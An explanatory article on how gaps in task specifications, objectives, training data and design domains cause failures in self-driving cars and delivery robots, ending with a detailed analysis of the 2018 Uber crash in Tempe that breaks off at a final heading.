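# How gaps in task specification and training data cause failures in self-driving cars and other robots

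## What does it mean to specify a task for a machine?

A task specification is everything that defines what a machine should do: the rules its programmers write, the objective its software is designed to meet, the examples it learns from, and the limits on where and when it may work. An omission is a situation, object or exception that the specification leaves out and the machine later encounters. Self-driving cars and delivery robots encounter omissions often because they work on public streets. Most omissions do no harm, but some have ended in deaths, as in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when a self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road.

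Self-driving cars and delivery robots now work among the public in large numbers. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, reports having driven more than 200 million miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Food delivery robots have used Chicago's pavements since 2024.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar list of the ways designers express what they want, and warns that any of them may omit consequences that become important once a system acts. It adds that a gap alone does not make a specification unsafe, because the danger depends on the task, the surroundings and what the machine can do; a chess program, for example, does not need a rule about ambulances.

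### Four ways to instruct a delivery robot

Suppose the makers of a robot that delivers meals along the pavement want it to reach an address quickly without hitting anything. A human courier given that instruction would fill in much of what it leaves unsaid. The robot has only what its makers manage to put into its software.

They might start with written rules: keep to the pavement, cross when the signal shows "walk", and stop and go round anything solid in the way. Each rule ties an action to a condition, and where no condition matches, the robot carries on. Suppose the police have strung tape across the pavement at chest height. The tape is above the robot, so nothing solid blocks its way, and no rule mentions a cordon. The robot therefore rolls under the tape into a crime scene. ZDNet Korea's article on delivery robot accidents, *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란*, reports that one robot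 crossed a police line at the scene of a shooting in 2022. That alone does not prove that a rule was missing, since people sometimes steer these robots remotely.

An objective, or cost function, replaces the list of instructions with a score. Let T be the length of the trip in minutes and H the number of collisions, and let the cost be C = T + 1000H. The software compares possible trips and takes the cheapest. On a narrow stretch of pavement a wheelchair user is coming the other way. If the robot pushes on, the trip takes six minutes and the other person has to reverse to the corner. If it waits at a wide spot, the trip takes seven. The costs are 6 and 7, so the robot pushes on. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a study of the scores that researchers use to train driving software, includes this defect in a list of checks: a reward function is indifferent to any desired outcome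 that it leaves out. (A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.)

One repair is to add 5G to the cost, where G is the number of people who have to give way. Pushing on now costs 11, waiting still costs 7, and the robot waits. This works only because somebody thought of G. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on robots that learn what people want by asking them, writes the general form as a weighted sum, in which the software measures certain features of a path, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. The robot learns the weights, but the paper assumes that a set of candidate features already exists, so the robot can't learn a weight for a consequence outside that set.

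A score for one robot's trip can also leave out what several robots do together. One morning in late summer 2026, a cluster of delivery robots from the company Coco blocked a Chicago pavement. Coco said an error had caused several of them to reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). That may have been a plain mistake rather than an omission from the specification. Still, C = T + 1000H has no term for the crowding that results when ten robots each take the route with the lowest C.

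People usually teach a machine to recognise things by giving it labelled examples. They outline and name the walls, dogs, lamp posts and legs in thousands of pictures, and a training program adjusts the software until its answers match theirs. If none of the pictures shows a clean sheet of glass, the training doesn't teach the software to connect faint reflections with a solid object, and the robot may treat the glass side of a bus shelter as open air.

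Examples can also be demonstrations, which the machine copies. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a simulated robot arm that moves a cup of coffee. The arm should keep away from a laptop and a person, stay close to the table and not spill. Each recorded movement has 21 points with 109 numbers at each, more than two thousand numbers in all. But if the laptop was never near the cup's path, all these numbers fit equally well whether or not the person giving the demonstration cares about the laptop.

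Finally, the makers can restrict where and when the robot works, for example to twelve particular streets, between eight in the morning and eight at night, in dry weather. Suppose they require dry weather because the wheels slip on wet paving. If a water main bursts on a sunny morning, the robot will still drive into the flood, because the street, hour and weather are all allowed and the makers set no restriction on wet ground.

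### Where a car may drive, and who takes over

For cars, such limits are formally called the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that an automated driving system (the hardware and software that do the driving) is designed for. The entry *operational design domain* in a standard vocabulary of transport terms gives the example of a system designed for slow traffic on controlled-access motorways in fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

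Regulators rely on these descriptions. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

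The British standards body BSI (2023) uses the term "target operational domain" for the real conditions where a car is deployed, and notes that some of them may lie outside the design domain. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cyclists on a motorway. Designers may overlook them because the law forbids them there, but they occasionally appear. Marko and colleagues also argue that no description of a domain can be complete.

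Someone also has to make sure that the car stays within its limits. A pilot is supposed to avoid weather that the aircraft cannot handle. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that a car without a driver has to do this for itself, and that it also needs a safe response when conditions change suddenly during a trip. Before a manufacturer can release its cars in California, the state DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to name the operational design domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. How well this works depends on what the car can detect. The delivery robot with a rain sensor, for example, drove into the flood without violating its limits.

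If a specification omits something, a human driver may still brake when the software doesn't. Driverless operation removes that safeguard, because no person in the car or watching continuously from afar is responsible for taking over. People may still help remotely. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives the car information, advice or a revised goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. Only the assistant's work counts as remote assistance, and a car that receives it is still driving itself.

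If the trip cannot or should not continue, the car tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Whether stopping reduces that risk also depends on where the vehicle stops. In January 2026, a Coco delivery robot stopped on a railway line in Miami and a train hit it, ZDNet Korea reported.

### Perception, prediction and planning

The classic automated driving system splits its work into three jobs. Perception identifies and locates the objects around the car. Prediction forecasts how those objects will move over the next few seconds. Planning chooses what the car should do. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe this pipeline as starting with sensors and maps that supply the information and ending with a control layer that turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and braking.

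Say a cyclist is approaching a parked van. The perception stage detects the cyclist twenty metres ahead, the prediction stage gives a high chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van, and the planning stage slows the car. Engineers can test each stage separately, which is a major attraction of the design. Its weakness is that planning can only use what the earlier stages pass on. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi following a long bus with a joint in the middle. The car's sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software kept the front half and ignored the back half, which the car then hit.

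*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, traces newer designs to this problem of interfaces. Engineers may tune perception for a detection score that has little to do with good driving, and prediction may produce forecasts that the planner cannot use. In the newer designs, engineers train the system end to end. A training program compares the final driving decision with the desired one and passes the error back through the whole network, adjusting every part to improve the driving.

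Tesla has publicly gone furthest in replacing handwritten rules with learned behavior. Version 12 of its driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of handwritten code with a single neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that "codifying human values was really difficult." His example, in the electric-car news site Teslarati, was a car choosing whether to drive through a puddle or go round it by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Hardly anyone would write a rule for that choice, but human drivers make it every day, and recordings of their driving show what they chose.

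Waymo also trains its system end to end but keeps separate parts. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that turns camera, laser and radar signals into objects, another that interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a third that predicts movements and proposes paths. A further layer checks every proposed path, and Waymo's 2026 article specifies the tests as physical constraints and traffic laws. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov explains in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end to end" describes how engineers train a system, and that they can train one with separate modules this way.

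None of this removes the need to specify the task. A Waymo car's task is specified by traffic laws in its checking layer, rewards in simulated training, examples from recorded driving, and the limits of its service area. Tesla dropped handwritten rules, but it still has to choose the training data. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit large end-to-end models with sensible responses to roadworks and emergency vehicles that nobody explicitly programmed, which is a real improvement on handwritten rules. They also accept that a model trained by imitation can struggle where examples are sparse or absent. They propose a second stage of training with rewards and invented scenarios, but designers must still decide what to reward and which scenarios to invent. Gaps may also be harder to find in training data, because an engineer can search a rulebook for the word "cordon" but can't as easily confirm that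 something is missing from millions of hours of video.

### Rare situations and changed conditions

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of situation that are each rare but that, taken together, a machine meets regularly. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, and each happens once in ten million miles. A car then meets some odd event every thousand miles on average. A fleet that drives two million miles a week meets about 2,000 of them, but it meets any particular kind only about once in five weeks. Fixing one kind removes one ten-thousandth of the odd events the fleet has trouble with.

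Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use, and it need not involve anything rare. If the delivery robot is trained in Phoenix in June and sent to Chicago in January, nearly every picture it takes will show snow on the pavement, which is ordinary there. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike anything in the training data, such as the first image of a snowdrift. The two problems need different remedies, because a few weeks of recording in Chicago would supply plenty of snow but might not include a rare event such as a burst water main.

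### When nothing is broken

An accident can result from a malfunction, in which some part fails to do what its designers intended, such as when a motor seizes or a program crashes. It can also result from an omission, in which every part may work as intended but the designers' intentions left something out.

Koopman and Widen illustrate this difference with two standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning behaviour, which it defines as a departure from the design intent. They object that this implicitly treats a system as safe if it does exactly what it was designed to do. ISO 21448 adds two other sources of danger. The specification may be insufficient because the requirements omit a case, or the performance may be insufficient because the technology reaches its limits, as when an object is beyond a sensor's range. They argue that even this standard assumes engineers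 can make a specification complete enough before release.

It can be impossible to tell from the outside whether a failure came from a malfunction, a limit of performance or an omission. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics robot drove into the glass side of a Chicago bus shelter and shattered it, and two days later a Coco robot shattered another. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports that Coco called this its first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries. Coco opened an internal investigation and Serve a review, but neither gave a cause at the time. The video would look much the same for each kind of failure, but the remedy would differ. A faulty brake would be a malfunction and need a repair. A laser that passes through glass would be a limit of performance and need a different sensor. Training pictures without any bus shelters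 would be an omission and need more pictures.

A specification can also cover a case and get it wrong. Koopman and Widen mention a driving system that its makers had programmed to roll illegally through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. This programming led to a safety recall, in which a manufacturer formally notifies the US regulator of a safety defect and its remedy, which may be just a software update.

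The difference affects what regulators learn about. California's testing rules define a system failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated driving system from driving reliably, and they count degraded performance too. A company that wants to deploy cars that can drive without a human fallback must also report the previous year's collisions, certain braking events and immobilised vehicles. Those reports reveal many omissions because they record effects regardless of cause. But a car that drives smoothly through a police cordon without touching anyone has not malfunctioned, crashed, braked hard or got stuck. Regulators would have to learn of it another way, perhaps through the notice of noncompliance that a California police officer can issue to the manufacturer.

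## Why can designers not list every situation in advance?

Decades before the first robotaxi, artificial intelligence researchers had trouble listing every situation in advance, even for problems far simpler than traffic. To prevent accidents caused by omissions, a self-driving car's designers would need to list everything it could meet and decide what it should do each time, all before release.

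### The qualification problem

The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), called this difficulty the qualification problem. He wanted a program to decide what to do by logical deduction, so it needed sentences giving the conditions under which an action works. His example is crossing a river in a rowboat. The boat needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to use, and anyone can still think of another.

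The rule "go when the light turns green" is also incomplete. The junction must be clear, the light must apply to the car's lane, no ambulance may be coming, no police officer may be signalling the car to stop, and the road beyond the junction must not be flooded.

Ordinary logic makes this worse, because adding facts never invalidates an earlier proof. Suppose a program contains the rule "a boat with oars and rowlocks can cross the river" and the fact that a particular boat has both. It can then prove that the boat can cross. If someone adds the fact that the boat has a hole in it, the proof still works, because the original rule and facts are unchanged. The only fix within ordinary logic is to add "and no hole" to the rule, and to keep adding conditions for other exceptions.

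McCarthy's solution was an open-ended rule that a boat can cross unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If it is told of a hole in the boat, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat can cross. McCarthy admitted that "unless something prevents it" looks empty, but thought it useful because it suggests planning to use the boat. However, the conclusion becomes a conjecture, which is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. A self-driving car makes the same sort of conjecture when it goes on green because it has found no reason to stop.

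McCarthy's argument is about what is practical, and he didn't claim to prove that a complete list is impossible. Legal chess moves can be listed completely because the rules determine what can happen, but there are no such rules for what can appear on a street.

Adding too many conditions could also make a car stay stopped at a green light because it wrongly judges that it can't go. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, found that the models sometimes invented extra conditions and so judged a possible action impossible.

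### Ordinary things in new combinations

Listing the components of scenes instead of whole scenes does not solve this problem, because the components combine in too many ways. Suppose designers list 10 road layouts, 8 kinds of weather, 6 kinds of lighting, 50 kinds of object and 20 things an object might be doing. That makes 10 × 8 × 6 × 50 × 20 = 480,000 scenes with one object. An engineer who spent one minute on each scene would need about four working years. With two objects in each scene, there are about 240 million combinations, which would take about 2,000 working years.

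Many features, such as speed and distance, are ranges rather than categories. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) therefore treats the possible scenarios as a space. Its volume is the product of the widths of all the ranges and the number of options in every category. Coverage is the share of that volume that engineers have verified. Because the widths multiply, engineers who verify the middle 90% of each of ten ranges cover only 0.9¹⁰ of the space, or about 35%.

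These figures overstate the problem, since most combinations need no special attention. A car that can handle rain and cyclists separately can usually handle a cyclist in the rain. But some combinations of ordinary conditions cause trouble. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking, each of which is normal on its own. Engineers often call such a combination a "corner case" and use "edge case" for a rare or novel situation that needs specific design attention. However, the survey found no agreed definition.

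The way familiar objects are combined can even change what the car should do. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), the safety engineer Philip Koopman describes a person standing with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but learning to recognize each of them does not enable the car to distinguish the two scenes.

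Roadworks produce many such combinations. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds driving simulations from dashcam video, lists cones and arrow boards, lane closures that contradict the map, and workers directing traffic with paddles or gestures. It adds that earlier research has mostly studied rare objects, layouts, behaviour and weather one at a time.

The list would also go out of date. Electric scooters, for example, were new to every driving system when they arrived, and they soon became common. Marko and colleagues point out that no one could ever finish the list, because anything physically possible can happen on a road.

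### Ten kinds of surprise, or 100,000

An incomplete list would be tolerable if the missing situations hardly ever came up. Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) explains why it might not be enough for engineers to drive for a long time, fix whatever goes wrong, and release the car once the surprises have nearly stopped.

In one hypothetical city, there are ten kinds of dangerous surprise, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. In another, there are 100,000 kinds, and a car meets each once in 100 billion miles. A car meets one surprise per million miles in either city, so engineers testing a fleet would at first see no difference between them. They drive the fleet 100 million miles in each city and fix every kind of surprise it meets.

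| | City with 10 kinds | City with 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Surprises per million miles at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Surprises met in 100 million miles | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different kinds met | almost certainly all 10 | about 100 |
| Surprises per million miles after the fixes | almost 0 | 0.999 |

In the city with ten kinds of surprise, the fleet has met each about ten times and the problem is nearly solved. In the other city, after about a year of driving two million miles a week, the fleet has met about 100 of the 100,000 kinds, and fixing those has removed 0.1% of the danger. Halving the danger there would take about 69 billion miles, or more than 600 years for the same fleet. Koopman's own version uses larger numbers but has the same outcome. After a billion test miles, engineers facing 100,000 kinds of surprise have improved the car from one surprise per million miles to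 one per 1.01 million.

The example shows what would happen on the road if every kind were equally common, every fix worked, and fixing one kind did nothing for the others. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" (another name for the long tail) on the slide that applies the idea to the real world.

Real roads surely produce a mixture of common and rare surprises. In *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020), Koopman gives a rule of thumb that the most common 10% of kinds of surprise cause 90% of the trouble. Fixing all of those would cut surprises tenfold. Progress would then become very slow, because the remaining kinds seldom come up twice. If that is roughly right, a company can't assume its early rate of improvement will continue. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably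 safe, and that the car must also be able to detect surprises and stay safe when they occur.

An unexpected situation may also affect many cars at once. Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled when a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, as Junko Yoshida reported in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* An average number of failures per million miles doesn't show whether the failures happened together, and when they do, engineers may not have time to fix a fault before it affects other cars.

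### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

McCarthy doubted that probabilities would fix his program, because people settle on the normal reading of a situation before they think of strange possibilities, let alone estimate the chance of each. But one can estimate the total chance of everything missing from a list without naming any of it. The method goes back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

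The Good-Turing estimate needs only two numbers from a log of events. If n is the number of events and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n.

Here is an invented log of 200 odd events that a fleet met in one city.

| Kind of event | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Object fallen from a vehicle | 70 |
| Animal in the road | 48 |
| Person directing traffic by hand | 32 |
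| Traffic lights out | 20 |
| Two other kinds, twice each | 4 |
| 26 other kinds, once each | 26 |

The estimate is 26/200, or 13%. If the fleet meets an odd event every thousand miles, it should meet a new kind about every 7,700 miles.

This works because any of the 200 events in the log could have happened last. For 26 of them, the log contains no other event of the same kind, so each of those would have been new if it had come last. That makes 26 in 200 a fair guess at how often the latest event is of a new kind.

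The guess is rough when the log is short. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.62/n, where n is the number of events in the log. The typical error is therefore up to 5.6 percentage points for 200 events and up to about half a point for 20,000.

After 100 million miles, when each log holds about 100 surprises, the estimate clearly distinguishes the two cities. In the city with ten kinds of surprise, almost certainly no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. In the city with 100,000 kinds, nearly every entry is the only one of its kind, so the estimate is close to 100%. Engineers have to keep logging the kinds they have already fixed, or the count will leave out repeats.

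The number of kinds of event seen only once depends on how designers sort the events. It rises if they split "animal in the road" into dogs, deer, geese and an escaped horse, and drops to zero if they file everything under "obstacle". In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) saw this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 14 activities by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, which gave 78 states and raised the share of the data in states with few examples. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the data fell in states with fewer than five examples. They got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions and took the match as a sign that the measure works across fields. The match may be weaker evidence than that, since fine enough categories will push any small data set towards 100%. For a car, a sensible category would be a set of events that call for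 the same response.

The estimate also assumes that the next event will occur under the same conditions as those in the log. Koopman describes a test car that encountered kangaroos in Australia. Its software judged an animal's distance by assuming its feet were on the ground, which fails when the animal is in mid-hop. Engineers could not have estimated the chance of this failure from a log recorded on another continent, however long.

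### The grid in ISO 21448

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, divides the situations a car may meet into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are invented, except for the kangaroo.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a parked van, which the car passes correctly | Area 2: low sun that blinds the camera |
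| **Unknown** | Area 4: a giant inflatable gorilla on a roof, which the car would ignore | Area 3: a hopping kangaroo, before the trip to Australia |

A situation is hazardous when it contains a triggering condition, the standard's term for a circumstance that turns a gap in the specification or a technical limit into dangerous behaviour. Engineers shrink Area 2 by improving the car or restricting where it may drive. To shrink Area 3, they first have to find the situations in it through analysis, simulation and test drives. Each discovery moves a situation from Area 3 to Area 2, and a successful fix moves it to Area 1. The maker continues this work after release by monitoring the cars in use.

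Developers can't be certain that Area 3 is empty, so the standard doesn't require this. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that they must instead reduce the probability that unknown scenarios cause hazardous behaviour to an acceptable level. To do so, they need some measure of situations that nobody has thought of. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that developers have to determine how much rare cases add to the remaining risk, even though they can't anticipate every such case.

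The Good-Turing estimate gives them a starting point, but on its own it covers Areas 3 and 4 together, because it counts new kinds of event whether or not they are dangerous. Suppose the car behaved dangerously in 2 of the 26 kinds that appeared once in the invented log. Then about 2 in 200 of the next odd events, or 1%, should be both new and dangerous, which is one every 100,000 miles. That number is very uncertain because it rests on only two cases, and it doesn't measure how bad the harm would be.

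Koopman thinks the standard's approach suits a system that helps a human driver, where catching 90% of the driver's mistakes is a real gain. A driverless car has to handle nearly everything, and if the tail is heavy, the search may cost too much to finish. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that this can happen even when all the evidence about known hazards suggests the car is ready.

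### Does a car need the list at all?

Human drivers pass a short test and then spend decades handling situations that nobody taught them about, mostly without disaster. Perhaps a car needs the same general competence rather than a longer list of situations. An industry developer quoted by Tech Brew (2026) argues that learning to drive by rote takes hundreds of millions of miles, but a system that can reason about how the world works and how people behave needs far less data.

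This concerns the weakest assumption in the heavy-tail example, that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families of 1,000, and a car that has learned to handle one member of a family can handle them all. A car that has learned to handle a mattress in the lane could then also handle a sofa or a wardrobe. The car meets some member of a given family once in 100 million miles on average, so after 100 million miles it has met about 63% of the families. The fixes now remove about 63% of the danger instead of 0.1%. Nobody has shown that real surprises group so neatly, but the disagreement is largely about how much learning to handle one surprise helps with others.

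*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* offers some support for optimism, noting that a rare case isn't necessarily a hard one, even if developers never saw it. But reasoning can't easily fill some gaps. Some are in perception and have no everyday name, such as a light haze that makes the software miss an object, and a car can't reason about a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Others involve local knowledge. In Pittsburgh, people reserve a parking space with a chair, and general intelligence alone wouldn't reveal that custom to someone who had never heard of it. Koopman adds that retraining sometimes fails even on the case it was meant to fix.

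So general competence would make a complete list unnecessary, but a developer who relies on that competence has to show that the car has it. More miles on familiar roads are poor evidence of that. Mobileye has a vast store of driving data, yet its *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) says that simply adding data brings diminishing returns on rare cases.

An average score can hide the answer. Pal and colleagues split accuracy into two parts:

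overall accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-covered situations + B × accuracy on the rest,

where B is the share of situations with too few examples. Say B is 13%, and a car responds correctly 97% of the time overall and 99% of the time in well-covered situations. Its accuracy on the rest is then only about 84%. In a car with general competence the gap would be small.

Developers could measure that gap by keeping one type of situation, such as every scene with an animal in it, out of the training data and then testing the car on those scenes. Testing on a random tenth of the video gives much weaker evidence, because most of those clips closely resemble clips in the other nine tenths. Tests of reasoning models on rare scenes have the same weakness if similar scenes were in their training data. Outsiders should choose which type of situation to leave out, and developers shouldn't be allowed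 to retry the test until the car passes. Koopman cites the "pesticide paradox" from software testing, in which debugging a program until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs that those tests can find.

Moving a self-driving car to a new city is another way to test its general competence, though it can't show how many miles would prove the car safe. If the car is generally competent, its rate of dangerous mistakes in the first weeks, before any local retraining, should be close to its rate at home. Needless stops must also count as mistakes, because otherwise a car could pass the test by stopping for every plastic bag.

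## What happens when a kind of road user is left out of the design?

Some designs omit things that everybody knows about. People often cross American streets away from marked crosswalks, and by 2018 Uber was training the operators of its self-driving test cars to watch for this. But the cars' software treated crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. On 18 March 2018 one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona.

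The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system, which was still under development, so an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. It was just before ten at night, the road was dry, and nearly all the street lights nearby were working. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

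Herzberg was crossing from the wide central strip, where decorative brickwork looked like a footpath. Signs on the strip directed pedestrians to the nearest crosswalk, 380 feet north.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system reported no sensor faults and tracked her until the crash. But it never labelled her a pedestrian, and its label for her and its forecast of her path kept changing.

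| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Standing still after each change, otherwise moving along the left lane |
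| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The car slowed slightly towards the end, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer right, around the object it had classified as "other". Herzberg was walking from left to right, into the space the car would have needed. At 1.2 seconds, the plan no longer worked, and the system registered an emergency for the first time.

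It then held back from braking for one second, as its designers intended. At 0.2 seconds before the impact, it sounded an alarm and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was moving at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How the software forecast her path

The system classified detected objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". It predicted an object's movement from its tracking history (the places where the system had already detected it) and a goal typical of that kind of object. For vehicles and bicycles in a lane, the goal was generally to continue along it. Pedestrians had an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. "Other" objects had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path.

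When an object's label changed, for example from "vehicle" to "bicycle", the system treated it as a new object and stopped using its past movement. This made the forecasts very sensitive to the label. Herzberg was hard to label because a person pushing a bicycle is a combination of ordinary things that is easy to leave off a list, and it doesn't fit neatly under "pedestrian" or "bicyclist".

From NTSB's measurements, she was about 10 feet from the central kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds she was about 20 feet from the kerb and just entering the left lane, so she was walking at roughly 6 feet per second. At that speed she would walk another 23 feet before the car arrived, which would put her 43 feet from the kerb. The car's lane ran from about 33 to 47 feet. A straight line through her two positions would therefore have forecast the collision nearly four seconds ahead, but at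 that moment the system was forecasting a vehicle driving along the left lane.

Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the system kept the label "bicycle", so it accumulated about a second of history while Herzberg walked about six feet sideways. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. The system seems to have given the goal more weight than the evidence of her movement, although NTSB cautions that the forecasts depended on many more factors than it includes in its summary.

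IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. According to NTSB's final report, however, the system could identify pedestrians and, if the "pedestrian" label persisted, might forecast a crossing away from a crosswalk from the person's measured speed and direction. It still gives the missing crosswalk as a reason why the system never applied that label to Herzberg. So it isn't clear how far the wrong labels came from an omission and how far from the limits of the technology. The missing goal is more clearly an omission. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, says the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

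Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's cars had also been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car. The Uber car struck something in only two. In one it hit a bent post at the edge of a bicycle lane, and in the other the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Perhaps people in the road had always got across in time, or the operators had taken over. Either way, a company that looked only at collisions would have seen no sign that its software could not anticipate a person crossing the road.

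### What braking could have done

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or by increasing its braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began.

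Uber said it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That worry is reasonable, since a car that stops suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle rear-ended an Uber car, though the NTSB doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of those 25.

The rule for what the system did after the pause is harder to defend. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the system used it. If not, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. The car would therefore brake hard for a collision it could barely avoid and gently for one that was slightly more urgent. The cost function for the delivery robot, C = T + 1000H, has a similar gap. H counts collisions, so one at 39 mph adds as much to C as one at 15 mph, and softening an unavoidable collision doesn't reduce C.

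How much would braking have helped at 1.2 seconds? The car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and at that speed it would cover about 23.2 metres in the time left. If a car starts at speed u and brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its final speed v is given by

v² = u² − 2ad = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 23.2 ≈ 48.

The impact speed v is therefore about 7 metres per second, or roughly 15 mph. (Subtracting the speed lost in 1.2 seconds of braking gives 24 mph, but a braking car would have taken longer than that to reach her.) The impact would have had about a sixth of the energy. The car would also have arrived more than half a second later, when Herzberg would have been about three feet further on.

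This calculation ignores any delay and assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. Under Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², longer than the time left. The same method gives these rough figures for other settings.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Slight slowing, as recorded | 39 mph |
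| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s² each second | about 34 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s² each second | about 22 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 15 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once, the most that police tests found the Volvo could average there | stops about 2 metres short |

The failure to forecast her path mattered far more than the one-second pause, which has attracted a lot of attention. The car was still 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed only about 140 feet to stop, even with the slow build-up of braking. Removing the pause and leaving the other limits alone would have cut the impact speed by only about 5 mph.

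### The operator and the company

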